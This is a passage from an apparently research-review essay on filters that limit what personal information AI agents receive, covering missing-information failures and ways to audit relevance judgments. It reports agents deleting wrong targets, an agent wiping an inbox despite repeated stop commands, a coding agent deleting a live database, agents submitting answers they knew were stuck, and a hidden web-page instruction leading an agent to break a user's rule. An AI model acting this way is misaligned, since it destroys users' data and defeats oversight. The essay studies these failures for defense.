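The last column shows the tokens spent on all 70 problems divided by the number solved. For the smallest selection, that is 6,876 × 70 / 25, or about 19,300. None of the differences in problems solved is statistically significant. Sam-Bodden predicted before the experiment that outlines would help, but reported that they did not (p = 0.75).

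The smallest selection uses few tokens, but making it required knowing the answer. Sam-Bodden used the correct solution to identify the files that needed changes, and then the functions within them. An agent with a new bug report has no such solution, and finding the right code is a large part of the job. The 19,300 tokens don't include those an agent would use in that search. In ContextBench, where agents searched for themselves, the best of the four models retrieved only 61 percent of the necessary lines.

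Zhou and colleagues' search has a similar limitation. It judges a shortened message by comparing the model's answer to it with the model's answer to the full message, so the model has to receive every detail first. That is fine for an experiment on old messages, but it wouldn't help a user who wants to keep those details from the company that runs the model.

Sam-Bodden's model made one attempt at each problem and could not run tests or open more files. A working agent could often recover from a selection that was too small, so the experiment may understate how well a small initial selection would do.

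### Luck in the search for a minimum

Sam-Bodden ran the smallest selection a second time with identical prompts and the model's temperature, which controls randomness, set to 0. The model solved 23 problems instead of 25. It failed four problems it had solved the first time and solved two it had failed, so about 9 percent of the outcomes changed. The selections with and without outlines also differed by two problems, which is no more than the difference between these two identical runs.

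A single run can't establish that a task needs a particular piece of information. If a booking fails after a filter removes the user's address, the address may have been necessary, or the assistant may have failed for some other reason.

Luck can also make a measured minimum too small. Suppose a version that lacks something important has a 9 percent chance of passing anyway. A search that tests 20 such versions and stops at the first pass has about an 85 percent chance (1 − 0.91²⁰) of accepting one. Zhou and colleagues judged each version of a chatbot message only once, so some of their minimums are probably too small. The nearly even split in people's preferences suggests that the error is modest on average. The researchers' rule for multiple-choice questions, which requires five correct answers in a row, makes this error much less likely.

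### Predictors trained for one kind of work

The minimum information a task needs is often small and depends on the model that will do the work. Asking a model to name that minimum beforehand is unreliable, and training a predictor to identify it works better. The best evidence comes from *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which used records of a person's past behavior to personalize a model's answers. Its method, ENOUGH, decides which records the model should see for tasks such as tagging films, predicting a product rating or writing a headline in the user's style.

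An ordinary search first finds up to 20 candidate records. ENOUGH then adds one at a time or stops, whichever has the higher predicted value:

value = gain + 0.4 × specificity − 0.10 × length

Gain is how much the model's answer improves compared with having no records. Specificity is how much more this user's record helps than a similar one from someone else, which shows whether the record is useful because it is personal or just because it is a good example. Length is the number of tokens added. The prediction accounts for records that could be added later, so ENOUGH can add a record that is useful only in combination with another.

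During training, ENOUGH learned from searches over many selections for tasks with known answers. Those searches used the same model that would later do the work, so ENOUGH could learn what that model needed. It outperformed eight other methods on all 24 measures across six tasks and two models. With Qwen3.5-9B, it tagged films with 53.9 percent accuracy, compared with 52.1 percent for the next best method. Its selections averaged 510 tokens, compared with 905 for the strongest competing method.

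Liu and colleagues also made ENOUGH continue selecting records past the point where it had stopped. One extra record improved the result in 18.0 percent of cases and worsened it in 16.9 percent. Three extra records improved it in 9.9 percent and worsened it in 35.9 percent. ENOUGH therefore stopped at about the right point on average, although it sometimes stopped too soon. When the candidate pool was small enough to compute the best selection exactly, ENOUGH's selection was sufficient in 81.8 percent of cases.

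ENOUGH is an exception to the pattern of poor predictions, within narrow limits. Its selections were insufficient in nearly one case in five, which is tolerable when the result is a slightly less personal headline but would be a serious problem if each one meant a failed booking. ENOUGH also had thousands of similar tasks to learn from. A service that books doctors' appointments all day could collect such data, but an assistant that receives a different request every hour could not. ENOUGH also penalizes only length, so a diagnosis and a favorite film incur the same penalty if they take up the same number of tokens.

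Minim, the small model that filters screens on the user's device, is another trained predictor that does well. Its scores depend on the task as well as the page. When Yu and colleagues left a shopping page unchanged but replaced the user's goal with general browsing, Minim's necessity scores for the checkout controls fell substantially. Minim kept 94.9 percent of the necessary elements, but labels determined which elements counted as necessary. Zhou and colleagues found that what looks necessary can be very different from what a model needs, so agreement with labels is weaker evidence than a completed task.

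Prediction is also easier later in the task. When an assistant is about to submit a booking form, the fields show most of what the clinic wants. *ToolMinimize* (2026) checks tool calls at this point. Agents' calls contained an average of 5.88 sensitive items, about 3.7 of them unnecessary, and included medical information even in travel and workplace tasks. Rewriting the calls removed nearly all the unnecessary exposure in four of five areas. More remained in travel because bookings require names and similar identifiers. A check this late can keep the user's religion from reaching the clinic, but the assistant already has it in its context.

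A filter can also avoid some predictions by asking the user. *ArguShield* (2026) sorts the values in a tool call into those to send, those to hold back and those to ask about. On standard tasks with four models, it reduced the rate of unauthorized release from 84 to 9 percent. Agents still completed 97 percent of tasks when a simulated user approved every request. Agents that were only told to be careful leaked no more than those using *ArguShield*, but they completed far fewer tasks. A real user would sometimes refuse or get tired of the questions, so 97 percent is probably the best case.

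## What happens when needed information is left out

Suppose a filter withholds the user's phone number from the assistant that books doctor's appointments, and the clinic's form requires one. The assistant may stop and report that it can't finish, or ask the user for the number. It may also enter a plausible number, such as an old one from last year's email, and report that it has booked the appointment.

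The wrong guess is the worst of these outcomes because the user thinks the task is done. A failure wastes the user's time and a question interrupts them briefly, but in both cases they learn that something is missing. After a wrong guess, they may not find out until the clinic calls the old number to move the appointment and gets no answer. By then the agent may have taken further steps that depend on the mistake.

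A test that counts only correct results scores a wrong guess the same as an admission of ignorance. *Sufficient Context* (2024), an early study of models that answer questions from retrieved documents, counts context as sufficient if the documents are enough to infer the answer. It sorts replies into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Newer tests make a similar distinction for agents, which can also look for the missing information or ask for it.

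### Removing tools in advance

Zhang and colleagues compared AgentSandbox with a simpler defense called a tool filter. Before the agent starts, a model picks the smallest set of tools that the task seems to require, and the harness removes the rest. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, the filter cut the average attack success rate from 44.4 to 8.9 percent. But with no attacker present, it cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 83.8 to 71.2 percent, or about 12 fewer of the 97 tasks. Completion fell by 19 points in banking and Slack messaging, fell by 12.5 points in office work, and did not change in travel.

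Zhang and colleagues blame the filter's coarseness. It removes whole categories of tools when it only needs to block harmful uses of them. Removing a banking assistant's payment tool stops it from sending money to a thief, but also from paying the rent. Timing probably contributes too, because the filter selects tools before the agent has read anything.

When the agent was under attack, it finished 60.1 percent of its tasks with the filter and 58.8 percent without it, because fewer attacks diverted it when the filter was on. The filter's value therefore depends on how common attacks are. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as a failed task, then by these averages the filter is worth using once more than about 3 percent of tasks come under attack. With a defense that withheld nothing and repeated the user's request after every tool call, the agent completed 85.8 percent of ordinary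 tasks, but 27.3 percent of attacks succeeded.

### Lines that matter only because of other lines

A relevance filter can also remove lines that are needed only to understand the lines it keeps. *Context Pruning for Coding Agents via Multi-Rubric Latent Reasoning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in SWE-Pruner, the small model that reads files for a coding agent and passes on the lines relevant to the agent's question. If the agent asks how a program validates login tokens, SWE-Pruner keeps the body of the validation function. It may drop the import statements that load other code the function uses, the header of the class the function belongs to, and the except clause that handles errors. These lines score low because they aren't about tokens, but the function makes little sense without them.

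SWE-Pruner learns a single set of odds for whether neighboring pieces of code should be kept or cut together. Relevant code usually comes in blocks, so those odds favor treating neighbors the same way. This makes SWE-Pruner more likely to cut a needed import at the top of the file when the code around it is irrelevant.

Wang and colleagues also give a more general argument. Let e be a line that answers the question and d a line that e depends on. Keeping e is worth 1, keeping e without d incurs a penalty M, and every line kept costs λ. The value of keeping d is then

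M − λ if e is kept, and −λ if it is not

With M = 5 and λ = 0.1, the import is worth 4.9 with the function and −0.1 without it, so no fixed score for the import can be right in both cases. This explains why the error is likely, but it isn't inevitable, because SWE-Pruner's scores vary with the question and the surrounding code. Personal facts can depend on each other in the same way. For example, the dose of a medication is useless without its name.

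Their remedy, LaMR, gives each piece of code two scores, one for relevance to the question and one for whether other relevant lines depend on it. It combines the scores using weights that vary with the question. An ordinary program created the training examples for the second score by tracing which lines depend on which. After LaMR prunes a file, another program restores missing headers, imports and closing brackets, and puts placeholders where LaMR removed code.

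The table shows results on the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Filter | Problems solved | Steps per problem | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 353 | 51.0 | 911,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Pruner | 360 | 41.7 | 701,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LaMR | 359 | 39.6 | 633,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 378 | 30.9 | 467,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-Pruner | 383 | 26.8 | 498,000 |
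| Claude Opus 4.6 | LaMR | 380 | 25.8 | 453,000 |

Wang and colleagues say they reran SWE-Pruner for this comparison, but its Sonnet 4.5 figures exactly match those in the original SWE-Pruner paper, which a fresh run would be very unlikely to produce. The Opus 4.6 comparison is more informative. SWE-Pruner raised token use by 6.6 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent had to reread files to recover missing code. However, the number of steps fell, which doesn't fit that explanation. The explanation fits better with their tests on questions about three code repositories, where SWE-Pruner increased both steps and tokens for Opus 4.6 on all three. With LaMR, the agent used fewer tokens than with no filter on two of the three.

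In these tests, an agent that noticed a gap could open the file again. In a code completion test, the model could not. With the full context, it produced exactly the right code in 40.5 percent of cases. With a target of fourfold compression, it did so in 35.5 percent of cases with LaMR and 31.5 percent with SWE-Pruner, which removed somewhat more text. Tracking dependencies, as LaMR does, therefore prevented only part of the loss in accuracy.

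Code is also an unusually easy case, because a program can trace its dependencies exactly. A parser can't find the dependencies between everyday facts, such as the effect of a broken ankle on weekend plans.

### Whether agents ask or guess

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could usually do and removed details, such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer. They then ran each altered task several times. They call a gap outcome-critical if every run failed and benign if every run succeeded.

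Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100 percent of 100 tool-use tasks at least once in three attempts, but 47 percent when information was left out. In half of the tasks, the missing information was critical to the outcome. The share solved rose to 78 percent when the model could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 fell from 100 to 42 percent and recovered to 74 percent. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 percent of attempts and gained 22 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent and gained nothing, though it had already solved 79 percent of the tasks without help.

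Vague wording can be harder for an agent to deal with than an obvious gap. Pu and colleagues found that phrases like "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail could make its absence easier to notice. A filter that makes a detail vague to protect it may therefore also make it harder for the agent to notice that it needs to ask.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. Each of its 300 tasks has three to five gaps, and the agent can't succeed without resolving all of them. A tool supplies the missing information, but only when the agent asks about a specific gap. The table gives percentages, and success again means at least one correct result in three attempts.

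| Model | Database tasks: full information | Database tasks: had to ask | Database gaps found | Programming: full information | Programming: had to ask | Programming gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

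These results understate how well the agents judge any single gap, because a task can have several. An agent with an independent 60 percent chance of finding each gap finds all four in a task only 13 percent of the time. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is about 34 percent, close to what Opus 4.6 achieved on database tasks.

The share of gaps found matters more for deciding what to withhold. In the earlier medication list example, withholding the list was better only if the assistant noticed it was missing at least 64 percent of the time. None of these four models reached that rate on either kind of task. But a required field on a booking form is much easier to notice than the gaps in this test, and newer models may do better.

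The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and built on false assumptions. Claude often noticed, but in 45 percent of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

Most of the gaps also became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of them when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent from the task description alone. If a harness let the agent ask questions only at the start, the agent would miss most of what it needs to know.

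### Guesses that change things

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work where a guess can do damage, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 instructions, varying how clearly each version described the action and its target and how much harm a mistake could do. The agents ran without anyone approving their actions, and a program checked what they had changed.

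| Harness and model | Correct and within scope | Wrong target or too broad | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

The agents did something wrong in 27 to 46 percent of all runs, and in 56 to 68 percent of the runs in which they acted. Missing information about the target did the most harm. When the instruction identified the target uniquely, 68 percent of the runs in which agents acted were correct and within scope. With the vaguest descriptions, only 9 percent were, and 75 percent affected the wrong target. The agents asked more often as the target became less clear, perhaps because they could see several candidates and ask which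 one the user meant.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5 percent). In terms of the inclusion rule, they responded to the chance that something was missing but not to the size of L.

Ji and colleagues recommend a harness with a built-in tool for asking the user, because Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in its own company's harness as in OpenCode. However, it made harmful mistakes equally often in both. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and unfinished plans rather than wrong guesses. The model received no answers to these questions during the test, so some of them might have led to correct results in real use.

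### What prompting and training change

Telling an agent whether the user is available can change how often it asks questions. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks under several prompts. When the prompt said the user was waiting to answer, the agent asked 266 questions, and being able to ask raised its average progress by 25.6 points. When the prompt said the user was very busy and should not be disturbed over minor details, the agent asked 124 questions, less than half as many, and the gain was 16.7 points, about a third smaller.

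Training can improve a model's judgment about what to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Considering only that reward and penalty, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25 percent chance of addressing a gap. The model also received a reward at the end based on the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it probably learned something more general than which details database tasks tend to lack.

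*CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked a question on 85.6 percent of vague instructions. The agent correctly judged whether to ask in 84 percent of cases across both vague and clear instructions. That would exceed the 64 percent threshold, but the paper's test measures whether the agent asks before answering, and gaps that appear halfway through a task may be harder to catch.

### Rules and reasons the agent never receives

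An agent that isn't told a file name may at least run into a problem, but nothing stops one that isn't told about a prohibition. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of missing information using 48 tasks, five models (including GPT-5.6 Sol) and four harnesses. The researchers removed the goal, the context or the restrictions from each task, then judged the agent against the original version. The environments included tools that could reach protected information or break the restrictions.

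Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how answers would have changed the results. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with that agent's average on the complete task. The table gives percentages of runs.

| What was missing | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both | Did both, estimated with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
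| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| The goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| The context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| The restrictions | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the restrictions were left out, agents finished as many tasks as before, but every finished task broke at least one rule, which a test of completion alone would not have detected. The small estimated gain implies that agents asked questions in only about 5 percent of these runs, since nothing was blocking their work. Ambiguous restrictions were still much better than none, with agents obeying them in 46.6 percent of runs.

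The agents could not knowingly follow a rule they were never given, so these results measure the effect of withholding a rule rather than the agents' willingness to follow it. The effect would be smaller in an environment without tempting tools. But a relevance filter could easily leave out a rule the agent needs. A rule against opening a certain folder may not resemble a request to prepare a schedule, and the agent needs the rule only if it comes across the folder.

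A harness can also lose a prohibition by accident. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting the contents of an inbox. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing without approval. In Yue's account, which Simon Willison reproduces, this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and the shortened history no longer contained the instruction.

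The missing instruction can't be the whole explanation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent carried on despite Yue's repeated commands to stop. Those commands were new, and compaction had not removed them when she sent them. Yue had also tried to delete every standing instruction to "be proactive" but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Whatever the cause, read-only access to the mailbox would have protected the emails.

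Agents can break rules they have been given. In another 2026 incident, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it hit an obstacle. The Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes the agent as saying that it "guessed instead of verifying" and violated every principle in its instructions. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but this one suggests that the agent had the relevant rules and did not know what its command would affect.

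Telling agents the reason for a rule and whom it protects can also help. Suppose the user doesn't want a relative at home to learn about a doctor's appointment. The filter tells the assistant not to leave a voicemail on the home phone, but withholds the reason because it is private. The assistant obeys, but then agrees to have the clinic send a reminder letter. It hasn't been told about the relative, so it can't predict that a letter would cause the same problem. The filter could have prevented this without revealing the secret by telling the assistant to have all messages sent to the user's mobile phone.

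### Repairing a selection that was too small

A harness can reduce the damage from a missing item by letting the agent escalate, showing it the names of withheld items without their contents, or making the agent's first steps reversible.

| Repair | Cost | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The user's attention and a delay | The item, if the user approves, possibly to an attacker who prompted the request |
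| Names of withheld items | A little extra text and some unnecessary requests | The fact that an item exists |
| Reversible first steps | Extra steps and a review | Nothing more, unless a step sends data to someone |

Escalation, which AirGapAgent uses, works when the agent notices the gap and the user considers the request carefully, and neither is certain. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those approvals may well be right, but someone used to approving nearly everything may not question a bad request.

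A list naming the withheld items helps with the first problem, because the agent no longer has to work out that something is missing. If the assistant sees "phone number: withheld", it has little reason to search old emails for one. LaMR's placeholders do something similar for code. The evidence that such lists help is mostly indirect. It comes from findings that agents ask more readily when they can see what the choices are, and may notice a deleted detail more easily than a vague one. A list can also reveal private information, as a folder named after an addiction clinic does. Using the same list of categories for every user would prevent this, although agents would sometimes ask for facts that don't exist. An attacker who takes control of the agent could also use the list to decide what to ask for.

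Reversible steps help even when the agent guesses. The agent can hold a slot before confirming it, or archive an email instead of deleting it. The harness has to enforce such steps, because the agents in Ji and colleagues' tests were no more careful when the potential damage was greater. Someone also has to check the result before it becomes final.

In the medication example, letting the user review the booking could reverse the decision. With a 5 percent chance that the clinic would want the list, and an assistant that noticed its absence only half the time, the expected loss was about 2.6 for withholding the list and 1.9 for including it. Suppose the clinic holds the slot while the user reviews the booking, which reduces the loss from an unnoticed gap from 100 to 10. The average loss when the list is needed but missing becomes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5, and the expected loss from withholding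 it becomes 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.3. Even if the review added 1 to that loss, withholding the list would be the better choice.

An assistant that guesses wrong can cancel a booking or restore an archived email, but it can't take back a disclosure. If it guesses that the clinic needs the user's full medical history and sends it, canceling the appointment won't get the history back.

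## How relevance judgments can be audited

A user can learn little about the filter from a successful booking. The filter may have passed on the user's religion and medical history along with their phone number, and the clinic would have confirmed the slot anyway. A booking may also fail for reasons unrelated to the filter. To judge the filter, an auditor has to know what information it selected and test what would have happened with a different selection.

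### What to keep on record

For the doctor's appointment, the auditor needs to know which facts were available, which ones the assistant received, which ones the filter withheld and why, who or what made each decision, and what anyone asked for later. The withheld facts are easy to forget. A log of what the assistant received can show that the filter passed on too much, but the auditor can't spot a missing address without the list of available facts.

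Surapani and colleagues propose recording, for every tool call, the task behind it, the chain of people and agents that authorized it, its inputs and outputs, and the policy decision with the rule that produced it. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28 percent of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments.

The record must also cover changes to the context after the initial selection. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a failure that spans two sessions. An agent reads a long web page containing a hidden instruction, and the page's length triggers compaction, which drops one of the user's rules. The agent then saves text from the page to its memory. In a later session, the agent loads that text and does something the user had prohibited. To trace this failure, the auditor needs a record of each transfer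 of the text and of the rules in force before compaction.

Records of an agent's context can show what the model was given, but not which parts influenced its actions. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, lists what entered the context and flags any evidence missing from its records. It can link a tool call to the model call that produced it, but it makes no claim about which text caused the model to act.

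Companies may also have a legal reason to keep records. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the organization in charge of personal data to follow the principles in Article 5(1), including data minimization, and to be able to demonstrate that it does. The article doesn't require a log of every filtering decision, but without some record of what its assistant received, a company would struggle to show that it had limited the data to what was necessary.

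### The log as a second copy of the data

A log of all 26 facts recreates the profile that the filter was supposed to protect. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log may also hold the model's intermediate reasoning and personal data the agent retrieved, which makes it a valuable target. They suggest encrypting sensitive fields, restricting who can read the log and for what purpose, and limiting how long the company keeps it.

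Logging labels instead of values also eases the problem. An entry such as "mental health: withheld, not needed to reserve a slot" is enough for most checks, and it reveals little if every user's profile has the same categories. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a design in which most fields are identifiers, labels and hashes, which are short codes computed from content. The content stays in its original store, and an auditor with permission to open it can use the hash to check that nobody has changed it. Screenshots are the main exception, because auditors need the originals.

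Hashes are weak protection for short facts. There are only a billion possible nine-digit Social Security numbers, so a thief could hash all of them and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

A log that nobody can alter is good evidence for an audit, but it makes it difficult to honor a user's request to erase their data. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found no agreed way to resolve this conflict. If the company erases the original data and keeps only its hash, the user gets most of what they asked for, but the auditor can no longer check the relevance judgment.

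### Replaying the task

The most direct test is to run the task again with one item changed. The auditor either removes a fact the filter passed on and checks whether the assistant does worse, or adds a fact the filter withheld and checks whether the assistant does better.

One replay is weak evidence, because an agent's results vary even when nothing changes. In Sam-Bodden's identical reruns, about 9 percent of outcomes changed. Suppose the assistant succeeds 60 percent of the time with the user's home address and 50 percent without it. If the auditor runs the task once each way, there is a 30 percent chance (0.6 × 0.5) that only the run with the address succeeds, a 20 percent chance (0.4 × 0.5) that only the run without it does, and a 50 percent chance that both runs end the same way.

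Comparing the agent's exact output has the same problem. *The Claws in Plain Sight* gave two models matched tasks with three different incomes, which the models were not allowed to use. Of the 60 pairs of tool calls with different incomes, 58 differed, but so did all 120 pairs with the same income, mainly in wording. The differences therefore don't show that income influenced the calls.

The auditor therefore needs many runs. A standard approximation for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, is

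runs per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 60 to 50 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 384 runs with the fact and 384 without it.

| Success with the fact | Success without it | Runs per condition |
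|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | about 20 |
| 60% | 50% | about 384 |
| 60% | 55% | about 1,530 |
| 90% | 88% | about 3,830 |

A fact that the task nearly always requires is easy to identify. Small effects like the one in the last row are harder to detect, but they can matter. In the earlier medication example, an item was worth including if it had more than about a 2 percent chance of mattering. Replay needs many runs to detect effects that small. Testing all 26 facts at 384 runs each, plus 384 runs for a shared baseline, would take 10,368 runs, and about one in 20 of the unnecessary facts would show a significant difference by chance.

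Replaying only part of a task takes less computation than replaying all of it. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before one decision fixed, edits the context at that point, and samples the model's next action several times with each version. This avoids differences that arise later for unrelated reasons. The method could show whether the assistant asks for a missing address, but not whether it would complete the booking.

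An agent may also recover on its own, so a replay needs a control. *ReplayRCA* (2026) returns an agent to an earlier step, changes its action and lets it finish the task five times. It also runs the agent five times from the same step with the original action. The difference between the two success rates is the estimated effect of the change. This method requires an environment that software can restore exactly. A real clinic's calendar keeps changing, so an auditor would need a simulated clinic, and the results would depend on how accurate the simulation was.

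Replay requires rerunning the agent's search for each deleted document, but it measures effects that a relevance score may miss. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted one of ten search results at a time and replayed the agent's search from that step. It found that a document's usefulness on its own did not predict its effect on a multi-step search.

Removing one item at a time can also mislead the auditor when two items supply the same information. Suppose the user's phone number is in their profile and in an old email signature. Removing either copy changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing both breaks the booking. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys methods that address this, including one based on Shapley values. A Shapley value is an item's average contribution across all possible orders of adding the items, so each copy of the phone number would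 get half the credit.

Finally, a replay only covers the case on record. If one clinic in 20 wants a list of medications, replaying a booking with any of the other 19 will make the list look useless.

### Comparing the selection with an oracle

If a search has already found a small selection that works, the auditor can compare the filter's selection with it. Where the two differ, the filter may have provided too much or too little. This comparison can mislead, because the selection found by search may not be the smallest that works and may not suit a different model.

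An audit should report both how much information a filter leaks and how much needed information it removes, because two filters can remove about the same amount and leak very different amounts. Yu and colleagues compared Minim's full rule with a simpler one that ignored sensitivity and kept the 20 percent of screen elements with the highest necessity scores. The simpler rule kept 94.5 percent of the elements the task needed, almost the same as the full rule, but leaked twice as much.

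Yu and colleagues' oracle removes every element labeled irrelevant, so its leakage is zero by definition. Any labeling mistakes therefore carry over into the oracle. The same would be true in ContextBench, where developers marked the code each problem needed.

### Asking people

Human labels are useful when the question depends on social norms, such as whether a clinic should learn a patient's religion, but people often disagree. When Zhou and colleagues asked five raters which of two versions of a text was more private, fewer than four gave the same answer in over half of cases. People often rated the two versions as equally private when models picked one as more private. The models also gave dates and times more weight relative to names than people did.

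An auditor should keep each rater's answer as well as the majority's. If three raters would share the user's allergies with a clinic and two would not, it makes little sense to mark the filter wrong for either choice, and it is better to let the user decide.

The raters in this experiment judged privacy, not what the task required, which also depends on the model.

Labels also need to specify what an item is for. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) labels each item in the context separately for every tool and value it might influence. An item may be relevant to a decision without being authorized to determine it. For example, the assistant can use the clinic's web page to find free slots, but the page shouldn't determine how much of the user's medical history the assistant sends.

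### Trying to infer what the filter withheld

An auditor can check whether withholding a fact protected it by giving another model what the filter passed on and asking it to guess the rest. Zhou and colleagues did this with the shortened messages and exam questions from their search. The table shows the percentage of details the models guessed correctly.

| Texts | Removed details | Details made vaguer |
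|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Legal questions | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| ShareGPT messages | 5.1 | 14.9 |
| WildChat messages | 7.7 | 11.9 |

In all four collections, details were easier to recover when they were made vaguer than when they were removed. In a related test on WildChat, the models' first guess at a person's name was right 90.3 percent of the time with the original message and never with the shortened one. For occupations, the rate fell from 85.4 to 8.0 percent.

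A correct guess shows that a fact leaked, but a failed guess is weaker evidence that the fact is safe. The two models that guessed, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are old, and newer ones might do better. They were also given one message at a time, while a clinic may have years of records about the same patient. The auditor should also check how often a model guesses correctly without a message, since some facts, such as whether an adult is married, are easy to get right by chance.

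### Why a filter's explanation is weak evidence

A minimizer can give a reason for every choice, and the record should include it. But a language model generates that reason as more text, which may not describe what caused the choice. An auditor can test the reason by changing the fact it relies on. If the minimizer withheld the user's exercise hours because "a dentist won't need them", it should be more likely to share them when the appointment is with a physiotherapist. If its choice stays the same, the reason was probably incomplete or wrong.

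*The Claws in Plain Sight* provides some indirect evidence, though it tested what agents disclosed, not the reasons filters gave. The researchers searched the models' replies for language about prohibitions and exceptions, then compared the results with the personal data in their tool calls. Two DeepSeek models disclosed prohibited data in 26 sessions and never described doing so as an exception. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the most language about authority and requirements but disclosed data least often. The searches were simple and exploratory, but an auditor who read only the replies would have missed many disclosures.

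Asking a second model to judge the filter's choices takes little effort, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the filter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. As a result, the judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves. Similarly, if a filter withheld the user's home address from a doctor's office, a judge would approve if it also classed the address as information the office shouldn't have, as Gemini Ultra did.

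Adding more judges helps less than it might seem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent opinions a panel of k judges is worth, where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / 4.13). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one item on average. Even 100 judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.5 votes.

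Judges from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found their errors about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and models built for making decisions. None of these experiments tested judgments about what an agent needs to know, so the correlations could be higher or lower for those judgments. An auditor can measure them by including cases where the correct answer is certain, such as a form that won't submit without an address.

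### Checking every tool call

Auditors can also check what leaves the agent. *ToolMinimize*, published in August 2026, intercepts each tool call after the agent writes it and before the tool receives it. The software works in four stages:

1. Find personal data in the call, including indirect clues such as the name of a cancer hospital.
2. Score the exposure.
3. Decide which data the tool needs.
4. Remove the rest, make it less specific, shorten it or replace it with a dummy value.

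The score adds up sensitivity × exposure × u for every item found. Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for software on the user's device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. The factor u is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does.

Suppose a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, and the agent sends an outside weather service the cancer center's name, street address and postal code. These have sensitivities of 4, 3 and 3, so the call scores 10. The service needs only a city. After *ToolMinimize* changes the location to "New York, NY", the score is 0.

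A developer has to specify what each tool needs, which the researchers estimate takes 5 to 15 minutes per tool. Otherwise, the software assumes that a tool needs all its required fields and none of its optional ones.

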